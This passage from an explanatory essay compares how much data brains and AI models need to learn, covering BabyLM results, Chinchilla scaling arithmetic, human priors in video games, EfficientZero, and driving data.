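Another kind of error signal, the gap between expected and actual reward, is common in the cortex. *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex* (2025) reports recordings from five cortical regions in nine mice. Some neurons signalled the current gap, and others signalled gaps that had accumulated over as many as six steps. These signals reflect how wrong the expectation was but don't identify the neurons responsible. A scheme like Roelfsema's could turn them into corrections for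 individual neurons, though these recordings don't show that the brain does so.

### Does a failed search count against the brain?

Hinton had spent decades looking for a learning rule that a brain could run and that would work as well as backpropagation. His forward-forward algorithm learned slightly less well, and about two months later he began to think that backpropagation might be better than whatever the brain does. The huge amount of knowledge that models hold per connection also suggested this.

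Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, replied in 2023 that failing to find an equally good biological rule does not show that the brain lacks one. That seems right, although a failed search can still be evidence, and it is stronger evidence the more of the possible rules it has covered.

The search for the brain's learning rule seems to have been limited. Researchers have tried a handful of ideas, mostly in small networks, while engineers have spent decades adapting network designs and software to backpropagation. Many of the researchers were also trying to match backpropagation as closely as possible. They already knew that in the kind of network behind prospective configuration, activity shifts before the connections change, but they treated this as a nuisance and looked for ways to suppress it. This approach is unlikely to find a rule that beats backpropagation,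 because it counts every departure from backpropagation as a mistake.

Some evidence supports Hinton's inference. Researchers have used backpropagation to train networks with a trillion parameters, and no biologically plausible rule has worked at close to that scale. Backpropagation is the best known rule for learning from most of the internet with a large data centre, but that doesn't show it is the best rule for learning from very little data, as the brain must.

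Hinton's slides suggest why the best learning rule might differ between brains and AI models. For a brain, "synapses are much cheaper than training cases", and he argued that it then helps if neurons fire somewhat randomly, because the noise stops a large network from fitting a few examples too closely. A model trained on trillions of words needs that protection much less. If evolution shaped the brain's rule for short lives and plentiful synapses, that rule is unlikely to be ideal for a data centre too.

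### What would settle it

Neuroscientists first need to find out which rule the brain uses. Daniel Yamins and his colleagues at Stanford simulated 1,056 networks with different learning rules and found that they could identify the type of rule by watching some of the units over time. In principle, the same analysis could work on recordings from an animal.

Experiments could also test cases where the two rules predict different changes. In the bakery example, a missing bell makes the bread connection stronger under prospective configuration and leaves it unchanged under backpropagation. Researchers could run a similar test on a mouse that has learned to expect both a sound and a smell, if they could measure the right synapses. Harnett's method could also help if his group recorded from neurons one or two steps removed from those that control the display. Under backpropagation, the error signal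 such a neuron receives should depend on how strongly it drives the controlling neurons.

Even if we knew the brain's learning rule, we would still have to test whether it is better than backpropagation. Engineers would have to train two identical large artificial networks on the same data, one with each rule. They would need to run this comparison twice, once with the 200 million or so tokens of language that a child gets and once with trillions. Backpropagation could easily do better with trillions of tokens but worse with 200 million, in which case Hinton would be right about how to build a chatbot, though the brain's rule would be better for learning from the amount of language a child gets.

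## How much more data do models need than people?

Patel estimates that a person takes in 200 million tokens during childhood, which assumes they hear or read about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, someone awake sixteen hours a day would take in 32,000 words a day and about 210 million by age eighteen. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model that trains on 10 trillion tokens gets 50,000 times as much language as the person, and one that trains on 200 trillion gets a million times as much. When Patel calls the difference close to a million-fold, he is using the upper part of his range.

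Published estimates of what children hear are compatible with Patel's. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a study of young children and estimates that a child has encountered between 100 million and 1 billion words by age thirteen. Patel's hourly rate gives about 150 million by that age, near the bottom of the range. The paper puts the training text of modern models at around 10 trillion words, which is 10,000 to 100,000 times the child's total. The organisers of BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on small amounts of text, calculate that DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla saw over 10,000 words for every word a thirteen-year-old has heard. So the ratio is probably between 10,000 and a million, with the word counts for children and models each uncertain by a factor of about ten.

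These ratios compare how much language each learner received, which may be very different from how much it needed. Much of a model's training text covers subjects that most people never study, such as Norwegian tax law and diesel pump repair. A model might need far fewer words to learn only what a typical eighteen-year-old knows. Researchers can test this by training a model on only as many words as a child receives and measuring how much it learns.

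### Models trained on a child's ration

BabyLM has run this test every year since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Teams train a model on at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The official collection contains speech to children, film subtitles, other conversations, children's books and Wikipedia articles in simple English, but teams may swap in their own text. A model may go through its text about ten times. Teams may use a larger model as a teacher, but its words count towards the limit. The rules don't limit computation, partly because the organisers doubt that any entry uses more than a child's brain does.

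The best-known test in the competition, BLiMP, measures grammar. It has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", and a model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

The table compares models with people on this test. The scores for people and for GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 competition, come from a review by Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading Strict-Small entries as of 8 September. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the top Strict score as of 6 May.

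| Learner | Training text | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 10 million words | 81% |
| Best of ten leading entries, September 2026 | 10 million words | 73% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 100 million words | 86% |
| Best entry, May 2026 | 100 million words | 81% |
| One person | | about 90% |
| Group of people, answers combined | | 96% |

The lower scores in 2026 don't mean that the methods got worse, because the 2024 competition had no limit on rereading and entries now also have to do well on tests of other abilities. But progress has been slow. For the 2025 competition, the organisers retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit and used it as the model to beat. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the winning Strict entry for language tasks averaged 58.4, against 63.0 for the best version of GPT-BERT. In Strict-Small, the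 winner was slightly ahead, with 58.3 against 57.3.

In September 2026 the leading Strict-Small model had an overall score of 42.25, which was 0.45 points higher than the best entry from any other team. Yang and colleagues built it with Qiushi Engine, an AI system that designed and ran the experiments itself. The score is an average of nine measures, not the percentage of English that the model understands. Two of the nine measure how closely a model's behaviour resembles human reading and word learning, and models usually score very low on these. On the Strict track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) reports 43.92 for its own model, which was sixth of 55 at the time, and 40.73 for a plain GPT-2 model that the organisers supply for comparison.

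The small models are weakest at following what happens in a story. If somebody moves a key from a drawer to a box, a five-year-old can say where the key is. The ten leading Strict-Small models answered between 17 and 29 per cent of such problems correctly, where guessing among the five options would give 20 per cent. They also scored close to chance on questions about everyday physical actions. This is less surprising, because the models were trained only on text and a child has experience of actions like opening drawers and dropping spoons.

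Some kinds of grammar are also much harder for models than their overall scores suggest. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" to the front, although "is" comes first in the sentence. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on fewer than 100 million words hardly beat guessing at forming questions, and that increasing the training text from 10 million to 50 million words did not help. Several studies indicate that children have roughly adult grammar by the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words. In this comparison the model learns less than the child, although it gets at least as many words and reads each of them several times.

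The evidence is mixed on whether children do better because adults speak to them in simple, well-chosen sentences. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 models got the same grammar score from 4.3 million words of conversation with children as from the same amount of Wikipedia, but another experiment in their review found an advantage for child-oriented text. This evidence doesn't suggest that choosing better text would bring models up to a child's level.

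On BLiMP, some of the 2025 entries did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta that had trained on trillions of words. The extra text evidently added little to the Llama model's basic grammar, and probably mostly taught it facts, reasoning and how to pick up a task from instructions. BabyLM's organisers considered testing this last ability but dropped the idea because it did not develop reliably in models trained on so little text. They cite research in which the necessary circuits formed only after a model had trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times what Patel's eighteen-year-old has encountered.

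The competition therefore gives good evidence that people need less language than today's models, but it doesn't confirm a ratio of 10,000 or a million. Nobody has measured how much text a model would need to match an ordinary eighteen-year-old at everything language can teach.

### Would a bigger model need less data?

Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each example, so a model as large as a brain might learn from as little data as a person does. Patel argues that it could not, using a formula for how a model's error depends on its size and the amount of data it is trained on.

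Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained more than 400 language models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra error from too few parameters, and the third is the extra error from too little data. A, B, α and β are constants, and Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

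Suppose an engineer has a fixed amount of computation. Training takes computation in proportion to N × D, so 1 per cent more parameters costs as much as 1 per cent more data. If one of these lowered the loss more than the other, the engineer could improve the model by shifting computation towards it. In the best possible split, which researchers call compute-optimal, both lower the loss equally. The rest takes four steps:

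- A 1 per cent increase in N shrinks the second term by about α per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in D shrinks the third by about β per cent. Equal benefits mean that α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.
- The parameter term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together are (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
- With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears. If the model now trains on a smaller amount of data, D′, the loss above E is just B/D′^β.
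- For the loss to stay the same, B/D′^β must equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Rearranging gives D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the Chinchilla constants, D/D′ is about 8.5. A compute-optimal model that needed 10 trillion tokens would still need about 1.2 trillion if it had infinitely many parameters, roughly 6,000 times what a person gets. Increasing the parameter count from Patel's estimate of 5 trillion to the brain's 100 trillion would cut the data needed by a factor of only about 4.5.

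Patel rounds the limit to ten and says that other constants would not change the nature of the result. Later work supports him, with constants that lower the limit to about 7. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, found faults in the original fit and estimated α at 0.35 and β at 0.37. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, used 0.35 for both.

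### What the formula assumes

The limit of 8.5 applies only to compute-optimal models. Many models are much smaller than is compute-optimal for their data, because small models cost less to run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens. Its parameter term is large, so extra parameters would help it more. The Chinchilla constants imply that unlimited parameters would cut the data it needs by a factor of 55, and Besiroglu and colleagues' constants imply a factor of about 170. Even with the larger reduction, it would need about 90 billion tokens, or 450 times as many as a person gets.

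Using the formula this way also means extrapolating far beyond its evidence. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models with at most 16 billion parameters, and no experiment can test a model with infinitely many. A huge model trained on very little text tends to memorise it and predict new text badly, so the formula may well overestimate how well such models perform. Two models with the same loss can differ in skill, because a misplaced comma and a wrong step in an argument add to the loss in the same way.

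The formula's most important assumption is that the training method stays the same. Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models on text with almost no repetition and used a standard design throughout. A different method could change B or β, and fairly small changes would have large effects. Halving B would cut the data needed to reach a given data term by a factor of 12 with the Chinchilla constants, or about 7 with the newer ones. So Patel's calculation is a strong argument that making the same kind of model bigger won't close the gap, but we can't tell from it how different a better method would have to be.

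### Getting more out of scarce data

Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much models gain from reading the same text repeatedly. Up to about four passes were nearly as good as an equal amount of new text. Later passes helped less and less, and their fitted curve implies that even unlimited rereading would be worth only about 16 times the original text. That would help a developer who is running out of web pages, but it is small compared with a 10,000-fold gap.

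Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a model could do with 200 million tokens, which happens to be almost exactly Patel's figure for a childhood. Adding parameters and passes over the text eventually made their models worse, because the models began to memorise it. The researchers prevented this by pushing the parameters towards zero about 30 times more strongly than usual. They also trained several models separately and averaged the predictions. They projected that, with unlimited computation, the combination would need about a fifth as much data as their ordinary method. They also reported using 17.5 times less data when they trained an already pretrained model further on mathematical text.

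Changing the model's design has brought smaller gains. Brasoveanu and colleagues built a network in which some parts pass on how words relate to each other, separately from the words' own features. With 10 million words of training data, this raised the best grammar score from 68.2 to 70.7 per cent.

Feedback can sometimes replace a large amount of text. Mayer Martins and colleagues trained a small model on BabyLM text and then had it write 331,200 short stories that began "Once upon a time". A larger Llama model scored each story for readability, coherence and creativity, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring stories more likely. After 90 million words of ordinary training and 1 million words of this interaction, the model wrote higher-scoring stories than a model with 500 million words of ordinary training.

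That ratio is less impressive than it looks. The million words cannot include the 331,200 stories, so the figure understates how much practice the model had. The teacher also judged the final stories, and the model had already learned to win its approval. In a version that began with 900 million words of ordinary training, the interaction barely changed most of the other language scores, although the score for keeping track of objects rose slightly, from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent. A version that began with only 20 million words learned almost nothing from the teacher except to write longer stories.

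In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported a tenfold saving in a later stage of training, where models learn which answers people prefer. Developers usually show people pairs of answers and record which one they choose. They train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In the standard version, people compare only answers that the language model wrote before this training began.

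Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64 choices, so later choices were between the improved model's answers. Their method also estimates how uncertain the reward model is, and selects pairs of answers for which the choice is hard to predict. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it trained a 9-billion-parameter model to perform as well as the standard method did with 200,000.

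A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the human choices, and the same model judged the results. Real people are less consistent, and nobody knows how much of the saving would remain if they made the choices. Asghari and colleagues also expect a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but they extrapolated that figure from the curves. Earlier work on choosing comparisons well had reported savings of two to five times, so a tenfold saving is a considerable advance even if the thousandfold one never appears.

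None of these methods has come close to cutting the data needed for general language learning 10,000-fold. Their reductions also can't simply be multiplied together, because Kim and colleagues' result already includes rereading and larger models, and a better way of learning preferences doesn't reduce the trillions of tokens a model needs beforehand.

### How many experts does a skill need?

Patel argues that models also need far more teaching than people in post-training, the stage after pretraining. If the trillions of tokens were just a slow start, he says, a trained model should learn further skills with as little teaching as an educated adult, who doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. He says that developers instead need at least hundreds of experts for each skill. The experts write example answers, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes.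 His examples come from job advertisements at Mercor and Surge, two companies that recruit such experts. One is for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and others are for lawyers to write realistic securities filings or consultants to write market research.

The advertisements show that AI developers buy very specialised help, and Patel adds that the industry supplying it earns billions of dollars a year. We can't infer from either fact how many experts are needed to teach a model a skill. A company that sells a model to millions of users may keep paying for expert work long after the model matches a typical employee, because even slight improvements are valuable at that scale. The model also has to handle every firm's documents, while a new assistant only has to learn one firm's habits. Patel's "hundreds" is best read as an informed estimate of how many experts developers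 use, which could be well above the minimum.

Some experiments suggest that a pretrained model can learn to answer questions well from very few further examples. In *LIMA*, Chunting Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a pretrained model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen questions with good answers, without reinforcement learning. People judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases. The researchers concluded that a model gets almost all its knowledge in pretraining and needs only a little further training to learn how to present it.

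In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model by having it attempt a single maths problem over and over. Its score on 500 other problems rose from 36 to 73.6 per cent, the same score it reached when trained on about 1,200 problems. Most of the gain came from learning to set out answers in the expected form, but some came from getting better at maths.

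Both results contradict a rule that every skill needs hundreds of experts. They don't show that trained models learn new skills as people do, because both models' pretraining data probably included plenty of similar material. Wang and colleagues' model had been trained on an especially large amount of mathematics. By contrast, much of the know-how for an office task such as laying out a securities filing to a law firm's standards never reaches the public internet. Patel's account is most plausible for tasks like this, but finding out how many experts are enough would take a controlled experiment in which more and more experts contribute examples of one task.

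Developers can also train one model on another's answers. Patel cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that openly available models are about four months behind the best private ones. He thinks their developers catch up quickly because they can train on the leading models' published answers, even though they cannot copy unpublished training tricks. If so, a company that follows needs far fewer experts than the one that went first, although the knowledge originally came from people.

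Models may be able to do office work despite needing so much data. Patel points out that a developer pays for the training once and can spread the cost over billions of sessions, so a method that would be absurd for training one employee can be very profitable. Common tasks suit this approach because developers can collect examples of them in advance. It works less well for jobs that regularly involve problems unlike any in the training data, and Patel counts software engineering as one of these. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote in June 2026.

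## Does the data gap come from the learning method or from what people start with?

The small models in BabyLM start from random parameters and learn only from text. A child hears the same number of words but also sees and handles objects, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such differences make the most dramatic comparisons unfair. For example, DeepMind's program AlphaStar studied about 18 years of human play in the strategy game StarCraft II, then practised against itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years. A person can become competitive in well under a year, but already knows what an army, a base and a cliff are.

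If the essay is right, most of the data gap should disappear when people and networks start with the same knowledge. Researchers can't erase what a person knows, but they can design a task in which that knowledge is useless.

### A video game without its clues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which a figure has to fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink blob. Players got no instructions. The researchers then made other versions, and most of these changed the pictures but kept the layout and rules. A new group of 120 people played each version.

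| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
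| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

Turning the picture on its side, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about 3 minutes.

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Hiding where the objects were slowed people down more than hiding what they were, so the general idea that a distinct object is worth investigating seems to help more than knowing what a key is for. With all the clues hidden, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The true average time may be above 20 minutes, because the slowest players were probably the most likely to quit.

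No artificial agent could solve this game, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game, in which a robot has to reach a princess. People finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 actions. Another group, who played with unfamiliar textures, needed two minutes and 6,500 actions. The agent, which learned by reinforcement learning with a bonus for curiosity, took about 4 million actions in both versions. In further tests, it needed significantly more actions only when things that worked alike no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many. Dubey and colleagues think this is because its type of network has a built-in assumption that similar patterns mean similar things, so even this agent didn't start from nothing.

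The agent needed about 1,300 times as many actions as people in the ordinary small game, and about 600 times as many when the textures were unfamiliar. Hiding all the clues slowed people elevenfold in the larger game. If it slowed them as much in the small game, the agent would still need about 120 times as many actions as they did. On this rough estimate, knowing what things look like explains a factor of about ten and leaves a factor of about a hundred unexplained.

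Prior knowledge also accounts for some of that hundred, because the players still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves the figure left and that games have goals. The researchers made one version that also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and they found it extremely hard themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gap would remain if people had no useful knowledge at all.

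Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game with hidden rewards, people went straight to the princess and ended the game, while an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Practising in an imagined game

A better learning method can also reduce how much play an agent needs. The Atari 100k benchmark gives a program 100,000 moves, or about two hours, to learn each of 26 old video games. The human players who set the standard also had two hours to practise. Earlier programs needed far longer. DQN, a program from 2015, used about 925 hours per game, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) calculates that some later ones used the equivalent of 52.7 years.

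Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, introduced EfficientZero, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it:

- One network turns the current screen into a compact summary.
- A second network takes that summary and a possible move, and predicts the next summary and the points the move will earn.
- Before each real move, the program uses these predictions to try out 50 imagined moves, and then chooses the most promising option.
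- The program stores its real play and goes back to it many times, searching again for better moves as its networks improve.

On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human players score 100 per cent, EfficientZero's median score across the 26 games was 109 per cent, and it beat the human players in 14 of them. The most important change from its predecessor was to train each predicted summary to match the summary of the screen that came next. Without this change, the median fell to 34 per cent. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) raised the median to 129 per cent and the mean to 243 per cent.

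A few games account for much of that mean. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) lists Breakout, Boxing and Krull as fairly easy games that inflate the mean, and EfficientZero V2 scored nearly 14 times the human level on Breakout. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean of 157 per cent but a median of 71 per cent for a different program. On the detective game Private Eye, EfficientZero V2 scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000.

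The failures seem to come from missing prior knowledge. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. A person can guess this goal from a glance at the screen. Random moves almost never get the chicken across, so a program may never learn that crossing earns points. EfficientZero V2 scored 0, while people scored about 30.

But in the fast games with frequent rewards, these programs beat people after the same two hours of play, even though only the people could draw on experience from childhood. This is good evidence for the essay's view that artificial networks can learn from little real experience, at least in small, closed worlds.

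But these programs also practice a great deal without playing the real game. During training, EfficientZero returns to stored moments about 31 million times, and nearly every time it searches through 50 imagined moves again. That adds up to at least 1.5 billion imagined moves, or about 15,000 for every real one. Playing that many moves at the game's normal speed would take over three years, but four graphics processors completed the whole training in seven hours.

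Byrnes, commenting on the essay, argues that imagined practice should count when we compare machines with people. If AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, could learn the rules from 100 real games and simulate the other 40 million, he would still want to know about the 40 million. People also replay and imagine things, but they mostly stop paying attention to the world while they do, which takes up time they could have spent learning from the world. Another commenter suggested that the brain might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes finds that implausible.

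If he is right, nobody fits three years of imagined play into two hours, so people must learn more from each moment. For an engineer with a slow and fragile robot, however, real experience is scarce and imagined practice is easy to generate. EfficientZero has closed much of the gap in how much real experience is needed for some games, but its results don't show that its method makes better use of practice than the brain does.

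The approach also works in larger worlds. Dreamer 4, a 2025 program described in the essay, learned to simulate the building game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It then practised only inside its simulation and learned to find diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions in a row. Earlier programs used 100 times as much data and did worse. Developers have not yet trained leading language models this way on a general scale. According to the essay, doing so should greatly reduce the data needed but require more computation.

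### What fits in a genome

Patel argues that the genome is too small for evolution to have done for people what pretraining does for a model. He puts the genome at 3 gigabytes, which is one byte for each of its 3 billion letters. But each letter is one of only four, so it needs just 2 bits, and the whole genome takes about 750 megabytes. A leading model takes up terabytes. The brain has 100 trillion synapses, so the genome has only one bit for every 17,000 of them, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. It therefore can't contain a list of synapse strengths that our ancestors learned.

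This argument rules out inheriting a trained network but not inheriting useful priors, because a short rule can apply to billions of synapses. In one experiment described in the essay, researchers first trained a language model on patterns with no words, generated by simple rules on a grid. The model then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. A small program can therefore give a network a useful start, although this speedup is tiny compared with a 10,000-fold gap.

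Patel thinks it more likely that evolution found good settings for learning and good learning goals. A learning goal determines what counts as an error or a reward, such as pain, hunger or curiosity. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist whom Patel interviewed, thinks the goals are more important than the settings.

Curiosity is the best-supported example. Agent57, a DeepMind program with a built-in reward for novelty, beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a larger Atari collection, including some in which points are very rare. But it needed 52.7 years of play, so the curiosity reward made hard games learnable without making the learning quick. According to the essay, Byrnes also doubts that rewards explain most of the human advantage, and credits the brain's learning method instead.

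In vision, a different learning goal has greatly reduced the data needed. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of video, about three months of waking life, from cameras that 34 young children wore on their heads. The network is given one full frame and a tenth of another from a fraction of a second later, and has to fill in the rest. Because the first frame shows what things look like, the network has to use the visible patches of the second to work out how those things moved.

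The researchers can then have the trained network predict what would happen if one small patch of a picture moved. If the patch is on a cup, the network predicts that the rest of the cup will move with it and the table will stay still, which shows where the cup ends. With no labelled examples, the network came close to specialised systems at following motion and finding objects, and it correctly identified the farther of two points over 90 per cent of the time. A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks.

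Hiding equal shares of both frames, instead of nearly all of the second, made the results much worse on the same video, so a better learning goal can greatly reduce the data a network needs. Aw and colleagues think a genome could specify the goal, the network's layout and the ways of querying the network. If so, a child would be born with a better way of learning from video, and the learning method and the starting point would overlap.

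The result covers only a small part of what a child learns. The network learned no language and wasn't tested on objects that disappear from view. Aw and colleagues compared it with other AI systems, not with children, and wrote the test questions themselves.

### Does eyesight make up for the missing text?

The essay also argues that children get far more data than their word count suggests. Its appendix corrects a calculation by Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres connect each eye to the brain, and measurements on guinea pigs suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits per second. Both eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second eye adds only about a fifth more data. That gives 12 million bits per second, or 2,400 trillion bits by the age of twelve. The largest training set of an openly available model in the comparison has 40 trillion tokens, or about 160 trillion bits, so the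 child receives about 15 times as much data.

Patel estimates that all the senses together provide tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which is thousands of times fewer. The estimates differ so much because nobody has a good way to measure how much there is to learn from a view. By the essay's method, an hour in a garden provides about 11 billion tokens, over fifty times the language a person encounters in an entire childhood. Most of that hour is spent seeing the same leaves, and the essay acknowledges that it doesn't correct for such repetition.

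Blind people provide a better test of whether the amount of sensory data explains why people need so little text. If it does, losing sight ought to make learning much harder. Byrnes estimates from memory that over 99 per cent of the data reaching the brain is visual, and that sight and hearing together make up over 99.5 per cent. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at tasks that need the missing sense.

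This is strong evidence that the amount of sensory data doesn't explain the gap, but sensory experience could still be part of the explanation. A blind child can still learn by touch that a cup has an inside, that it falls when let go, and that other people may want it. A model trained only on text has to learn all this from sentences. Perhaps a fairly small amount of the right experience is enough, and the other 99 per cent of sensory data adds little to general intelligence.

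### Learning to drive

Driving is the most popular example because the numbers are so far apart. When the essay was written, Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers had covered 10 billion with its driving software switched on. The table converts these miles into hours at an average of 30 miles per hour and compares them with Patel's 20 hours of practice and with all the hours a sixteen-year-old has been awake, assuming sixteen hours a day.

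| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of driving | 6.7 million | 330 million |
| Compared with 20 hours of practice | 330,000 times | 17 million times |
| Compared with 16 years awake | 70 times | 3,600 times |

Counting childhood shrinks both ratios by a factor of nearly 5,000, though this is generous because it treats an hour of infancy as equal to an hour of driving. Patel says a gap of at least 1,000 to 10,000 times remains after including childhood, which fits Tesla's miles but not Waymo's. Miles driven are a poor measure of training data, because a company may never use most of its uneventful footage and Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles.

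A higher standard could explain some of the remaining gap. Twenty hours may prepare a teenager for a driving test, but a company has to show that its cars are safe in situations that almost never happen. If a hazard turns up once in a million miles, a fleet has to drive about 100 million miles to encounter it 100 times. The teenager has driven about 600 miles and has probably never encountered it. But people expect her to brake when a ball rolls into the road, because she learned growing up that a child may run after it. More hours of driving footage are an inefficient way to learn this.

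The essay's main explanation for the data gap in driving is network size. Tesla's current car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, and the brain has about 3,000 times as many synapses. Larger networks need less data, and giving a small language model unlimited size would reduce the data it needs by a factor of 55 to 170. If driving follows the same pattern, size could account for the 70-fold gap with Waymo but not the 3,600-fold gap with Tesla. The car's memory also limits only the network that steers the car, so a company could train a much larger one in a data centre and test it in simulation.

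Imagined practice can't explain the remaining gap, because Waymo and Tesla both already use it. Waymo's simulator is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds, and Tesla built its own simulator from its cars' video.

Robots raise the same problem without the limitation of a small onboard computer. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, so the arm must be good enough for useful work. Yet AI systems trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended tasks with such machines. Evolution can't have prepared anyone for a particular robot arm, but the operator already knows a lot about cups, doors and what people want, which a robot's network may have to learn from the demonstrations.

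Byrnes accepts that the comparison should include what people learn in childhood. He proposes giving any existing general learning method the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with as many videos and books as it can use, and then thirty hours in a real car with very little instruction. He says no known method would learn to drive this way, and that if one could, somebody would have used it already, because it would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. He also rejects the idea that such a system is possible today but too large for a car or too expensive to train.

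No company has done it, but that is only indirect evidence, since a full attempt would be expensive. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) provides a small hint. It trained a single model on all 26 games in Atari 100k, and the model reached 110 per cent of the human score. STORM, an earlier program that learns each game separately, reached 114 per cent, so learning many games together had not made the model better at learning each one. But Atari games have little in common, and 26 of them are a poor substitute for the experience a person gains in childhood.

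The essay's author replied to Byrnes that a few ideas are still missing, especially for learning continuously from new experience. But he gave a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of nonstop, varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's car computer. Two years is less than a fifth of the time a sixteen-year-old has been awake, so measured by total experience, the system would learn at least as efficiently as the teenager. It would still need almost 600 times as many hours of driving as Byrnes allows.

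## Do trained models learn new tasks as quickly as people?

Byrnes would give a machine eighteen years' worth of experience before its first driving lesson. A trained language model has already had a rough equivalent of an education, so we can compare it with an educated adult on a task that is new to both. On Hinton's view, the model should learn new things as quickly as his well-educated physicist does. How accurate this prediction is depends heavily on whether the model has to retain what it learns.

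### One rule about word order

In his 2023 reply to Hinton, Huszár used the example of telling a learner a single rule about word order, such as that adjectives come after nouns. A person who hears the rule once can say "a dog brown" immediately and can still do so a week later. A network that learns word order from examples by backpropagation needs many sentences to pick up the same pattern.

Today's leading chatbots can apply such a rule as soon as a user types it in, and will write a whole story with the adjectives after the nouns. This is called in-context learning. The model processes all the earlier text to produce each new token, so the rule changes the activity of its units, and therefore what it writes, without changing any parameters. The rule isn't entirely new to the model, which has trained on plenty of French and Spanish, but people who took French at school have also seen it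 before.

When the user starts a new conversation, the model goes back to putting adjectives before nouns. Some products save notes from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones. The model can then follow the rule again, but it has to reread it each time.

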